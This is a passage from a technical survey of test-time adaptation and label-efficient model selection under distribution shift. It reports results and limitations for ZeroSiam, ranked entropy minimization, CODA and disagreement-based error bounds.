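|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by class | 29.0% | 30.9% | 38.8% | 40.7% | 52.9% |
| One at a time | 29.0% | 33.2% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 52.5% |
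| 15 corruptions mixed together | 29.9% | 14.3% | 39.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| Only misclassified images | 29.0% | 21.7% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 52.0% |

ZeroSiam had the best average in every row, although EATA did better on one of the five networks tested with mixed corruptions (41.3% against 39.3%). ZeroSiam also raised a Llama model's average accuracy on four sets of maths problems from 24.6% to 28.6%. The largest gain, from 3.3% to 13.3%, was on a competition with 30 problems, so it is only three more correct answers.

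The protection depends on the predictor. If its learning rate is zero, p and q stay identical and ZeroSiam becomes Tent. But even a fixed random predictor helps. On images sorted by class, a vision transformer reached 60.7% accuracy with a fixed random predictor, compared with 47.3% with Tent and 64.1% with the full ZeroSiam method.

Chen and colleagues say the design rules out collapsed solutions, and they prove under certain assumptions that training settles at an entropy above zero. But if p and q both assign probability 1 to "deer" for every image, the entropy and both KL terms are zero, which is the lowest possible loss. The protection must therefore come from the path training takes, and a developer who chose settings by the lowest loss could still select a collapsed model. The mixed stream had 750,000 images. ETA also still looked safe at that length, so a longer test would help show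 whether the protection lasts.

Ranked entropy minimization, from Han and colleagues, uses masks to slow the fall in entropy. It hides increasing parts of the main object in an image, for example 0%, 10% and 20%. The method assumes that predictions become less accurate and less certain as more of the object disappears. It then trains the model with two losses:

- **Consistency loss.** The prediction for a more heavily masked image should match the prediction for a less masked one, which serves as a fixed target.
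- **Ranking loss.** The less masked image should have the lower entropy. This loss is zero whenever the order is already correct.

The second loss lowers entropy directly only when the order is wrong, so the model is less likely to become certain of all its predictions at once. On fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions in a row, ranked entropy minimization reduced the average error from 55.8% to 39.2%, compared with 51.0% for Tent. Training on the true target labels reduced it to 35.7%, so the method achieved most of the improvement possible with labels.

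When Han and colleagues removed the two losses, collapse returned early on the smaller CIFAR images. The complete method avoided collapse, but its error on CIFAR-100-C images with altered brightness was 15.5%, compared with 11.8% for the unadapted model. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that some images violate the masking assumption and that the method lacks a rigorous proof.

As with ZeroSiam, a model that is certain every image shows a deer gets a loss of zero, because masking changes neither its answer nor its entropy. The loss is therefore unsafe for choosing settings. Han and colleagues instead based their settings on a search that measured true error on ImageNet-C, which they also used for their main result. This probably makes the result look only slightly better than it should, since the average error stayed between 38.9% and 40.6% for all nine masking schemes they report.

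### Spending labels where candidates disagree

A model can't do better on a check against labels just by becoming more confident. The same is true when an external program checks a language model's answers. Choosing settings using labels for 100 randomly chosen target examples worked well in Cygert and colleagues' experiments, and when no labels were available, selecting on a signal that training did not use often helped. CODA, Kay and colleagues' method described earlier, reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which images people should label.

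Suppose two classifiers give the same answer on 90% of images. Labels on those images can't show which classifier is better. If a developer labels 100 randomly chosen images, only about ten of the labels will help compare the classifiers. The developer could get as many useful labels from ten images on which the classifiers disagree.

CODA extends this to a pool of candidate models. For every unlabelled image, it calculates how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, weighted by how likely that label is. A person then labels the image with the largest expected reduction, and CODA updates its estimates and repeats the process.

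Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models. It found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half the cases, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. They report that it needed upwards of 70% fewer labels than the best earlier method. Over the first 100 labels, CODA's choices were closer to the best model than any competing method's on 18 of the 26 tasks.

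More labels did not always improve CODA's choice of model. On CoLA, a task about whether sentences are grammatical, its choice after 50 labels was 0.4 points less accurate than the best model. After 100 labels, its choice was 56 points less accurate than the best model, because CODA had switched to a model that gives every sentence the same label. It had overestimated how balanced the classes were. Assuming balanced classes also causes errors in InfoMax. Labeling a few randomly chosen sentences would probably have exposed the constant model.

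Labels on randomly chosen images are also useful for estimating the chosen model's accuracy. CODA deliberately picks informative images, so accuracy on those is a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary ones. And if developers keep generating new candidates to do well on the same labelled images, they can overfit to those images, as with any other validation set.

### Training a critic to find possible errors

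*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses disagreement to put an upper bound on a model's target error without target labels. A model's error is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels, so its target error equals its source error plus the change in that rate from source to target data.

That difference is unknown, so they train a second classifier, the critic, to make the same difference as large as possible. The critic tries to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it on target images. Apart from a margin for sampling error, the bound is

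target error ≤ source error + critic's target disagreement − critic's source disagreement.

For example, suppose a model has a source error of 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 25% of target images. The target error is then at most 8 + 25 − 3 = 30%.

The bound requires the critic's difference to be at least as large as the one for the true labels. This is plausible because the critic, unlike the true labels, is chosen to differ from the model as much as possible. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the condition holds almost always in practice, and that the bound is about as accurate on average as competing estimates. The condition can fail if the critic is too weak. The critic can be a linear classifier on the model's own features, so its strength depends on what those features preserve. Rosenfeld and Garg say that methods that align features across domains, such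 as DANN, are more likely to violate the condition.

The bound therefore becomes unsafe if developers tune a model to lower it. Suppose adaptation gives tumour images from a new hospital the same features as normal tissue from the original one. A critic that uses these features and agrees with the model on the original hospital's normal tissue must also call the new tumours normal. The critic then finds almost no extra disagreement, so the bound stays close to the source error while the model misses the tumours. A critic that uses features from a separate network could still find the disagreement if that network can tell tumours from normal tissue at the new hospital.
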